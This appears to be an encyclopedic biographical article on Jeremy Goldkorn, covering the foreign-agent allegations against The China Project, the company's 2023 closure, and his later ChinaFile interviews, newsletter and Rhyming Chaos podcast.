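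Another allegation was that Cheng had told Van Sant to promote a book by Peter Walker, an American consultant and a favourite of the Chinese state media. Goldkorn gave Semafor an email in which Cheng acknowledged that Van Sant was uncomfortable about this. Cheng explained that Walker could help the company find donors, members and readers if he got some coverage. Goldkorn said the email had also left the editors free not to publish, and that they never ran an interview with Walker or promoted the book.

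The email is good evidence against the charge of propaganda, but it shows a founder trying to exchange coverage for help with fundraising. Goldkorn wrote that no investor, board member or executive had ever tried to direct his coverage "for political purposes" or to promote the Party. Even if true, that statement does not rule out commercial pressure.

The allegation about a scientist was the most relevant to FARA because it involved an official Chinese body. Van Sant said that on 15 June 2020, the day she lost her job, Cheng told the staff about a conversation with the China Association for Science and Technology in Beijing. By her account, the association had told Cheng that American investigators were wrongly pursuing a Chinese scientist, and Cheng said, "We have to protect him."

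The company's lawyers did not deny this, according to Lenczycki. Goldkorn defended it as sound journalism. SupChina had long covered the wrongful prosecution of Chinese scientists under the China Initiative, a Justice Department counter-espionage programme that ended in February 2022 after many of its cases collapsed. He asked whether the *New York Times* was a Party operative too, since it had reported on the same subject.

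His comparison is fair as far as the topic goes. Reporters often take tips from interested parties, and a tip is not an instruction. But the association has a Party secretary, and "protect him" is a strange thing to tell journalists who have not yet established whether the man is innocent. Under FARA, it would matter whether the association asked SupChina to do anything, and Van Sant's account, as reported, does not describe such a request.

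Her last main allegation concerned Clarence Kwan, an investor and board member who had spent most of his career at the accounting firm Deloitte. He had been a director of the China Overseas Exchange Association, a body supervised by a Chinese government agency that cultivated ties with Chinese people abroad. The association later merged into an organisation belonging to the United Front, the Party's system for influencing people outside its ranks. In an email that Goldkorn passed on, Kwan told Semafor that the title was honorary, with no pay or duties. He said he had not believed at the time that the association had United Front ties, and that the merger happened after his involvement ended.

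Lenczycki found evidence against part of this defence. The company's lawyers had said that Kwan's role amounted to two trips to China, in 2013 and 2014, and ended before he joined the board. Archived pages of the association's website list him as a director for two terms, from 2013 to 2017 and from 2017 to 2021. SupChina's own filing shows that he invested in September 2016 and became a director of the company in May 2017. According to these records the positions overlapped, so the company's chronology looks wrong, although a website listing does not show that he did anything for the association.

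Kwan held $150,000 of the company's $4.68 million in convertible notes, about 3 per cent. This did not give him control, since Cheng had most of the votes, but Kwan was one of only two directors when SupChina offered shares to the public in 2021.

Lenczycki also counted more than 20 partners or sponsors whose leaders may have belonged to the Party or to alleged influence organisations. He found that about ten had paid the company up to $50,000 to sponsor events. One was the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong non-profit that sponsored a documentary screening in 2021. A sponsor paying $50,000 would have supplied a fifth of SupChina's event income for 2020, so the company had a financial reason to keep such sponsors happy. Lenczycki did not show that any of them had influenced an article.

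### How strong was the case?

Two Republicans, Senator Marco Rubio and Congressman Chris Smith, took up Van Sant's complaint. They said in a joint statement that her revelations showed how Xi Jinping's China tried to corrupt the media, and that agents of a hostile government should at least have to register under FARA. They and her lawyers called for an investigation.

Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, broke the story on 30 October 2022 but was sceptical of the charge. He wrote that Van Sant's declaration contained no strong evidence of a Chinese government role in the company and did not claim to. He thought she had instead raised a question about the motives of people who wanted a softer line on China, and that the company's finances did not suggest foreign support.

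James Palmer, a deputy editor at *Foreign Policy*, had criticised The China Project's coverage of human rights and knew about Van Sant's experience there, but he told Semafor that he saw no evidence for the "foreign agent" charge and considered the company a legitimate part of the debate. He did think Cheng had been trying to buy her way into "the system's good graces". Cheng said that neither she nor her team had ever felt pressure to avoid topics unwelcome in China.

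Palmer's reading fits the evidence best. The Walker email and the scientist remark suggest a founder who valued her connections and sometimes let them influence editorial matters, but they do not identify anyone in China who was directing the work. Goldkorn likewise wrote in his reply that Van Sant had not alleged any "source, vehicle, vector, or mechanism" for Chinese influence.

He also accused Rubio and Van Sant of racism. He argued that they had picked on the company because its founder and about half its employees were of Asian ethnicity, and that nobody would take similar allegations seriously if they concerned *Politico*, where Van Sant then worked. His suspicion was reasonable, given how many scientists of Chinese origin had faced baseless accusations, but he went too far in calling ethnicity the simple reason for the complaint, because Van Sant had described specific conversations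 and Kwan's specific post. Goldkorn also used guilt by association himself, writing that the company's closest link to the Party had been Van Sant, because she had once worked for Chinese state television.

Goldkorn also criticized Semafor. He said he had given Ben Smith a sworn statement contradicting Van Sant's, along with a great deal of evidence, but Semafor had published only her declaration and mostly ignored the rest. On 31 October the company's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner sent Semafor a 12-page letter demanding a retraction. Goldkorn's complaint about the sworn statement had merit, but the article quoted Cheng's email, Kwan's explanation and several of Goldkorn's own replies, linked to his full response and concluded that the evidence against him was weak.

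No government agency is publicly known to have acted on the complaint. In December 2022, Chris Smith told Lenczycki that investigating Chinese influence operations would be a priority once Republicans controlled the House. When the company closed eleven months later, Lenczycki (2023) repeated the accusations and quoted Rubio on the need for scrutiny, but mentioned no investigation, lawsuit or order to register. He had followed the story for a year and was unsympathetic to the company, so he would probably have reported any he knew of. A confidential inquiry remains possible. Van Sant has since become a senior fellow at the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), where she advises governments and private clients on Russian and Chinese political interference, according to C4ADS's *Shannon Van Sant*.

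### The closure

The company announced on 6 November 2023 that it was shutting down, according to China Briefing's *The China Project Media Company Announces Closure*. Its annual conference in New York the week before had been the company's most successful event. In The China Project's closing notice, Goldkorn and three colleagues wrote that they had learned that week that a source of funding they were counting on would not come through. They did not name the source or say why it had withdrawn.

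They also described a longer decline. People in both countries had accused the company of secretly working for the other side, and defending itself had been very expensive. Worse, the accusations had made investors, advertisers and sponsors harder to attract. Subscriptions were growing steadily but could not yet support the company. According to the historian Cunningham (2023) in *Weekly Wanderings*, the managers decided to close the company before they had used up its savings.

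Guterma, by then chief executive, told Reuters that the company did not have "a business model problem". He said that investors' interest had fallen sharply over the previous six months because of "economic and geopolitical headwinds", and that the company could no longer sustain its current size (Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *The China Project media company shuts*).

Kuo gave a fuller account of the political pressure in a series of posts on X the next day, which Lenczycki quoted. He blamed hostility to China in Washington for the legal costs, but thought it just as important that Chinese companies, and others with business in China, had been reluctant to sponsor The China Project because of its coverage of Xinjiang. If he was right, the company lost money because it published the kind of journalism that Van Sant accused it of restricting. Lenczycki's list shows that some sponsors with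 Chinese connections did pay.

Some of the tributes were also relevant to the dispute over human rights. In *‘The China Project’ media shuts, blaming ‘politically-motivated attacks’*, Hale (2023) reported for Al Jazeera that William Nee of the advocacy group China Human Rights Defenders praised the site's breadth and its "humanitarian spirit of empathy".

*US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, by Wang, Han and Patrick in the *South China Morning Post*, treated the closure as an example of how difficult it had become to stay neutral between Beijing and Washington. That difficulty is part of the explanation, but the company had been short of money long before Van Sant went to Congress. Its auditor's warning came a year before her complaint. Semafor's first article about the complaint noted that recent filings already showed the company was running out of money, which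 the complaint could hardly have caused.

The 2021 offering documents show how dependent the company was on its backers. At the end of 2020 it had assets of $310,163 and liabilities of about $7.5 million. Its first series of notes, totaling $2.58 million, had all come due by April 2021 and were still outstanding that August. The company owed much of its debt to Cheng, who had little reason to force it into bankruptcy, but other investors could not be expected to be as patient. Management warned that even if the offering raised the full $5 million, the company would probably need more.

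Subscriptions brought in only $134,627 in the first nine months of 2021. At the 2023 price of $120 a year, the company would have needed 12,000 more subscribers to cover its 2021 shortfall of $120,000 a month, and by 2023 it had also hired more staff.

Guterma's denial that the business model was a problem is therefore hard to accept. Many young companies lose money for years while investors wait for them to grow, but they fail if the investors lose interest. In 2021, SupChina had warned prospective shareholders that negative publicity, or a perception that its content was biased, could damage the business, and it had mentioned the political climate in both countries as a possible cause. The attacks probably made it harder to raise money and used up some of what the company had. It is impossible to calculate how much they contributed to the closure without knowing the size of the legal bills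 and why the last funder pulled out.

When the company began winding up, the people who had bought shares through the crowdfunding campaign were subject to the terms of the offering, under which shareholders would divide whatever remained after the company had paid its debts. Unless its finances had improved enormously since 2020, there would have been nothing left for them.

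## Work since 2023: ChinaFile, The China Week and Rhyming Chaos

On 10 December 2023, five weeks after The China Project announced that it was closing for lack of money, the German news service Table.Media published an interview with Goldkorn, *The atmosphere in the USA is reflexively anti-China* (Peltsch, 2023). Peltsch asked him about the accusations against the company and its sudden end. The headline sums up Goldkorn's complaint, and "reflexively" implies that Americans were hostile before they had looked at the evidence.

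The reaction to Shannon Van Sant's complaint partly supports him, but the reflex was stronger in Congress than among journalists, some of whom had examined her evidence and doubted it. The headline also omits the company's troubles on the Chinese side.

Goldkorn has worked on a much smaller scale since 2023, without a company to run. He interviews people for the online magazine ChinaFile and has produced a newsletter, The China Week, and a podcast, Rhyming Chaos.

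### ChinaFile

Goldkorn is an editorial fellow at ChinaFile, which belongs to the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation in New York, and is free to read. He mostly publishes edited conversations with people about their research, books, films or businesses. He also interviews authors for ChinaFile's event series, including Paul French in November 2024 and Joseph Torigian, the biographer of Xi Jinping's father, in April 2025.

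One of the earliest of these conversations, published in September 2024, was with the scholar and journalist Kejia Wu. She had written a history of China's art market, in which a censored, state-run system exists alongside a commercial one. According to ChinaFile, Goldkorn interviewed her in 2023 and updated the text with her by email the next year. He may therefore have originally intended the interview for The China Project.

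That December he published a conversation with Shirley Xinyi Cai, a doctoral student in political science at McGill University. Cai studies *caili*, the bride price or betrothal gift that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Danwei might have covered the same subject, but probably by translating a Chinese article about it. At ChinaFile, Goldkorn asks a specialist to explain it in English.

From autumn 2025, many of his interviews were with Chinese people living outside China, as part of a new ChinaFile project called Hǎi, the Chinese word for sea. Goldkorn, Xiao and colleagues (2025) described it in *Announcing Hǎi 海* as an experimental platform for "global Chinese stories". Their October newsletter listed a feminist open-mic night in New York, events at a Shanghai bookshop that had moved to Washington, and a long series of podcasts, most of them in Chinese. Danwei had selected material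 from the Chinese press for foreigners, whereas much of this newsletter would be useful only to people who could read Chinese or wanted to meet others who did.

Goldkorn explained the idea behind Hǎi in an interview with the ceramicist Chang Liu, one of the texts on ChinaFile's *How to Be Chinese and Progressive in 2026*. He told her that a global Chinese culture was emerging and that the San Francisco Bay Area was an obvious place for it to appear first. Liu grew up in Dalian, moved to America for graduate school and became a software engineer. She left her job in 2023 and took a beginners' pottery class. Her recent work draws on the flying figures in the Buddhist cave paintings at Dunhuang, which she knew from a book her parents had given her.

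Liu partly agreed with Goldkorn. She said people around her were more interested in Chinese culture than at any time since she arrived, though some of the interest was marketing. But after visiting a village in Hangzhou where young artists made and sold their work together, she said it was still impossible to find a similar community of people with a Chinese background in the Bay Area. Her answer suggests that the audience for this culture has grown faster than the culture itself. It also complicates the headline of the Table.Media interview, because Americans can evidently be suspicious of China and still like Chinese things.

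Beijing can also reach Chinese artists who move abroad. In November 2025 Goldkorn wrote about two festivals of independent Chinese-language film. Two days after the article's date, the IndieChina Film Festival announced its cancellation because the authorities had pressured filmmakers and participants living in China, according to ChinaFile.

His best-known interviewee is probably Jiaoying Summers, a stand-up comedian who fills theatres around the United States. When their conversation appeared in February 2026, she had three and a half million followers across three social media platforms. She had released a one-hour special on Hulu in 2025.

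The interview with the human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang, published on 24 March 2026, was closer to Goldkorn's own experience. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had cut much of the American funding for reporting on Chinese political prisoners, help for refugees and labour rights work. The cuts also forced Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, to stop most of its operations. It had resumed broadcasting to China by February 2026, but Wang argued in a ChinaFile essay that human rights groups should treat the cuts as a warning and look for funding elsewhere.

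Goldkorn asked Wang who might pay instead. They also discussed politics among Chinese people abroad, progress on women's rights that the usual indicators miss, and how the internet and AI are changing ideas about free speech. ChinaFile introduced Wang as someone caught between two forces that would both define her, much as the managers of The China Project had described their company. Wang's advice is sound but hard to follow, since The China Project had several sources of income and still could not replace the one backer who withdrew.

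### The China Week

The China Week is a commercial newsletter that Goldkorn writes for investors, policymakers, business people and journalists. He promises to bring them up to date in ten minutes a week. Some issues are free, while paying subscribers get everything, including the archive. It resembles the newsletter SupChina started with, except that SupChina had a staff.

Goldkorn published The China Week almost weekly in October 2025, with issues on the 10th, 19th, 25th and 30th. The first covered new Chinese restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, along with holiday spending, a pig-to-human liver transplant and the return of direct flights to India. Later issues covered the Party's next five-year plan and a meeting between Xi and Trump, which Goldkorn found "extremely underwhelming". He published three more issues in November and one on 9 December.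 The December issue covered American allies' alarm at Trump's National Security Strategy and a Chinese jet that had locked its radar on Japanese aircraft.

The newsletter then did not appear for eleven weeks. It returned on 24 February 2026 with an interview with Jiaoying Summers, probably the one ChinaFile had published free six days earlier. In March Goldkorn interviewed Parsifal D'Sola, a specialist in China's relations with Latin America, about Venezuela after the United States captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 1 April he sent out the Yaqiu Wang interview with a news round-up. The next day he sent out a conversation of more than an hour with Jesse Marks, a former US government adviser on the Middle East, about China and Iran after Trump's war.

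Goldkorn wrote in February that the newsletter should perhaps be called The China Quarterly, and offered paying subscribers a refund or two free months. In April he admitted that his emails still did not deserve the name China Week, but said he had enough lined up for a steady supply, according to *The China Week*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory.

The China Week seems to have stopped publishing the next day. In mid-June, the directory Reletter still listed the Marks interview of 2 April as the latest issue, and no later one is known. Reletter also labelled the newsletter "active" and "weekly", but those labels are not evidence that it was either. It counted 53 issues in about two years, so The China Week had often missed a week even before the long gaps of 2026.

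The interviews may have been better journalism than the summaries, but an investor who had paid for a ten-minute account of the week's news could not get it from an hour on the Middle East. Bill Bishop's Sinocism shows that one person can make a good living from a China newsletter, but that requires publishing reliably, and Goldkorn had two other jobs.

### Rhyming Chaos

Goldkorn's third job, *Rhyming Chaos*, is the furthest from China in subject. He hosts it with Maria Repnikova, a scholar of media and politics in China and Russia. They talk to scholars of political upheaval and authoritarian rule, and to people who have lived through them. The name presumably comes from the saying, often credited to Mark Twain, that history does not repeat itself but rhymes. Listening is free, and the hosts ask those who want to support them to buy a subscription.

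The earliest known episode is dated 21 February 2025, a month after Trump began his second term. The China Week calls Goldkorn the podcast's founder, and China Heritage's list names only him as that episode's interviewer, so Repnikova may have joined later. His guest was Geremie R. Barmé, the Australian historian with whom he had edited the *China Story Yearbook*. They discussed how a leader in the United States or China could commit a self-coup, which means seizing powers that his office does not give him. They also discussed what recent Chinese history could teach Americans about the "power grab" by Trump and Elon Musk, who was then leading DOGE.

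Barmé has set out the Chinese half of this comparison in *Contra Trump*, a series in his online journal, China Heritage. He counts four coups since the Communists took power. Mao overturned his own party-state in 1966, claiming to save the country from Soviet-style revisionism. In 1976 other Party leaders arrested key members of the Maoist government, and the old guard from before 1966 returned to power. Deng Xiaoping and other elders removed the head of the Party in 1989, and from 2012 Xi Jinping took control of one institution after another.

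Mao's attack on a government he led is the closest parallel to what Goldkorn and Barmé saw in Washington. But Mao faced no independent courts or elections, and the Cultural Revolution killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The United States still held contested midterm elections in November 2026.

Barmé returned on 4 October 2025 for a 55-minute episode called "A constant bombardment of noise and information: China, 1974 to America, 2025". The 1974 in the title refers to his own arrival in China. He told The Wire China in *Geremie Barmé on the Other China* that he arrived that October, aged twenty, on an Australian government exchange scholarship. The Cultural Revolution was in its ninth year. Loudspeakers broadcast slogans, music and editorials across campuses and villages, and the Party was running a mass campaign against Confucius and the disgraced general Lin Biao.

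The title invites listeners to compare that noise with what Americans now get from their phones. In both cases politics is hard to escape, and people who hear too much of it may give up trying to work out what is true. But in 1974 the Party chose everything that Barmé's fellow students heard over the loudspeakers, and listening to a foreign station could get a person into serious trouble. Americans in 2025 had too many voices to choose from, including a president who posted constantly, his opponents, foreign newspapers and a podcast by two critics.

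Barmé accepts that false equivalences are common in discussions of the two countries. He argues that real equivalences still deserve study, and suggests that the far left and far right may bend towards each other like the ends of a horseshoe. That theory describes similar behaviour better than it explains it. Xi rules through a disciplined party that he has spent years strengthening, while Trump has often worked around the institutions he leads.

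The comparison is more concrete in the episode of 3 December 2025, because the guest, Soyonbo Borjgin, had lost a job under each government. He comes from Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. His grandfather was an illiterate shepherd. His father became a university professor and went to prison for joining the 1989 protests. Soyonbo worked for *Inner Mongolia Life Weekly*, a state-owned Mongolian-language newspaper, during its last years.

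For decades the Chinese government encouraged minorities to learn their own languages. It then reversed the policy, cancelling classes in Mongolian, Tibetan and Uyghur, taking down street signs and closing newspapers. In 2020 it began a campaign against Mongolian language and identity. Soyonbo's paper closed, and he had to attend re-education classes. He moved to New York, where he delivered packages for Amazon and then joined the Mongolian service of Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, until he lost that job too because of DOGE's cuts.

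The Chinese government ended his career as a journalist in China while trying to change what Mongolians spoke and thought, whereas the American government only stopped paying him. He now writes a newsletter about Mongolian affairs from the United States and has published an article about his re-education.

Some episodes were mainly about other countries and mentioned the lesson for America in only a line or two. In January 2026, the historian James Carter discussed Yuan Shikai, the first president of the Chinese republic, who tried to make himself emperor. The idea for the episode came from an essay Carter wrote for Goldkorn's old site in 2020. In 1915, Yuan's American adviser, the political scientist Frank Johnson Goodnow, wrote a memorandum suggesting that monarchy might suit China better than a republic, and Yuan's supporters used it to promote his plan. Goldkorn and Repnikova list "democratic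 façades" among the episode's topics, and they returned to the theme later that month with the Singaporean activist Kirsten Han.

They introduced Han's episode by saying that Singapore had much to teach Americans "about their own future". That claim is too strong, because Singapore is a city-state that one party has governed since 1959, while American states run their own elections and often elect the president's opponents. Singapore is still a useful warning of how a government can hold regular elections while making life difficult for activists and the press.

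Two guests gave reasons to be careful with such parallels. In November 2025, Moshik Temkin, a historian at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discussed why historical analogies can be weak tools for understanding current politics and how to use comparisons constructively. He considers Trump a symptom of longer-term historical and economic changes. If he is right, the life of a foreign strongman explains only part of what has happened to Americans, and they need to study those changes at home.

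A few weeks earlier, Edward Schatz, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, had raised a different difficulty, that authoritarian governments differ a great deal even within Central Asia, according to the episode notes by Goldkorn and Repnikova. Anyone who warns that America is becoming "authoritarian" therefore also needs to say which kind of authoritarian country it is starting to resemble. Schatz also talked about the hopes of the 1990s, when people in Central Asia mistook the weakness of their new states for freedom.

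In the last known episode, of 25 March 2026, Seva Gunitsky, also of Toronto, compared the American crisis with the decline of the Soviet Union. He and the hosts discussed what outsiders can see and Americans miss about how much worse things can get. Goldkorn had long been annoyed by Americans who thought their own country was the normal one, and the podcast was devoted to that theme.

Rhyming Chaos had reached 42 episodes by then. Episodes came out about once a week in the early summer of 2025, but only three came out in the first three months of 2026. The China Week slowed down at about the same time. That spring, ChinaFile published Goldkorn's latest known interview, with Leise Hook, whom it described as an American cartoonist in Stockholm who had once worked in art museums in New York and Beijing.

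Reletter's *Hǎi 海* shows that the newsletter was still sending free issues in the autumn of 2026, with Muyi Xiao as editor and other writers taking over individual issues. Goldkorn is not among the writers listed there, and he has no known newer project as of December 2026.
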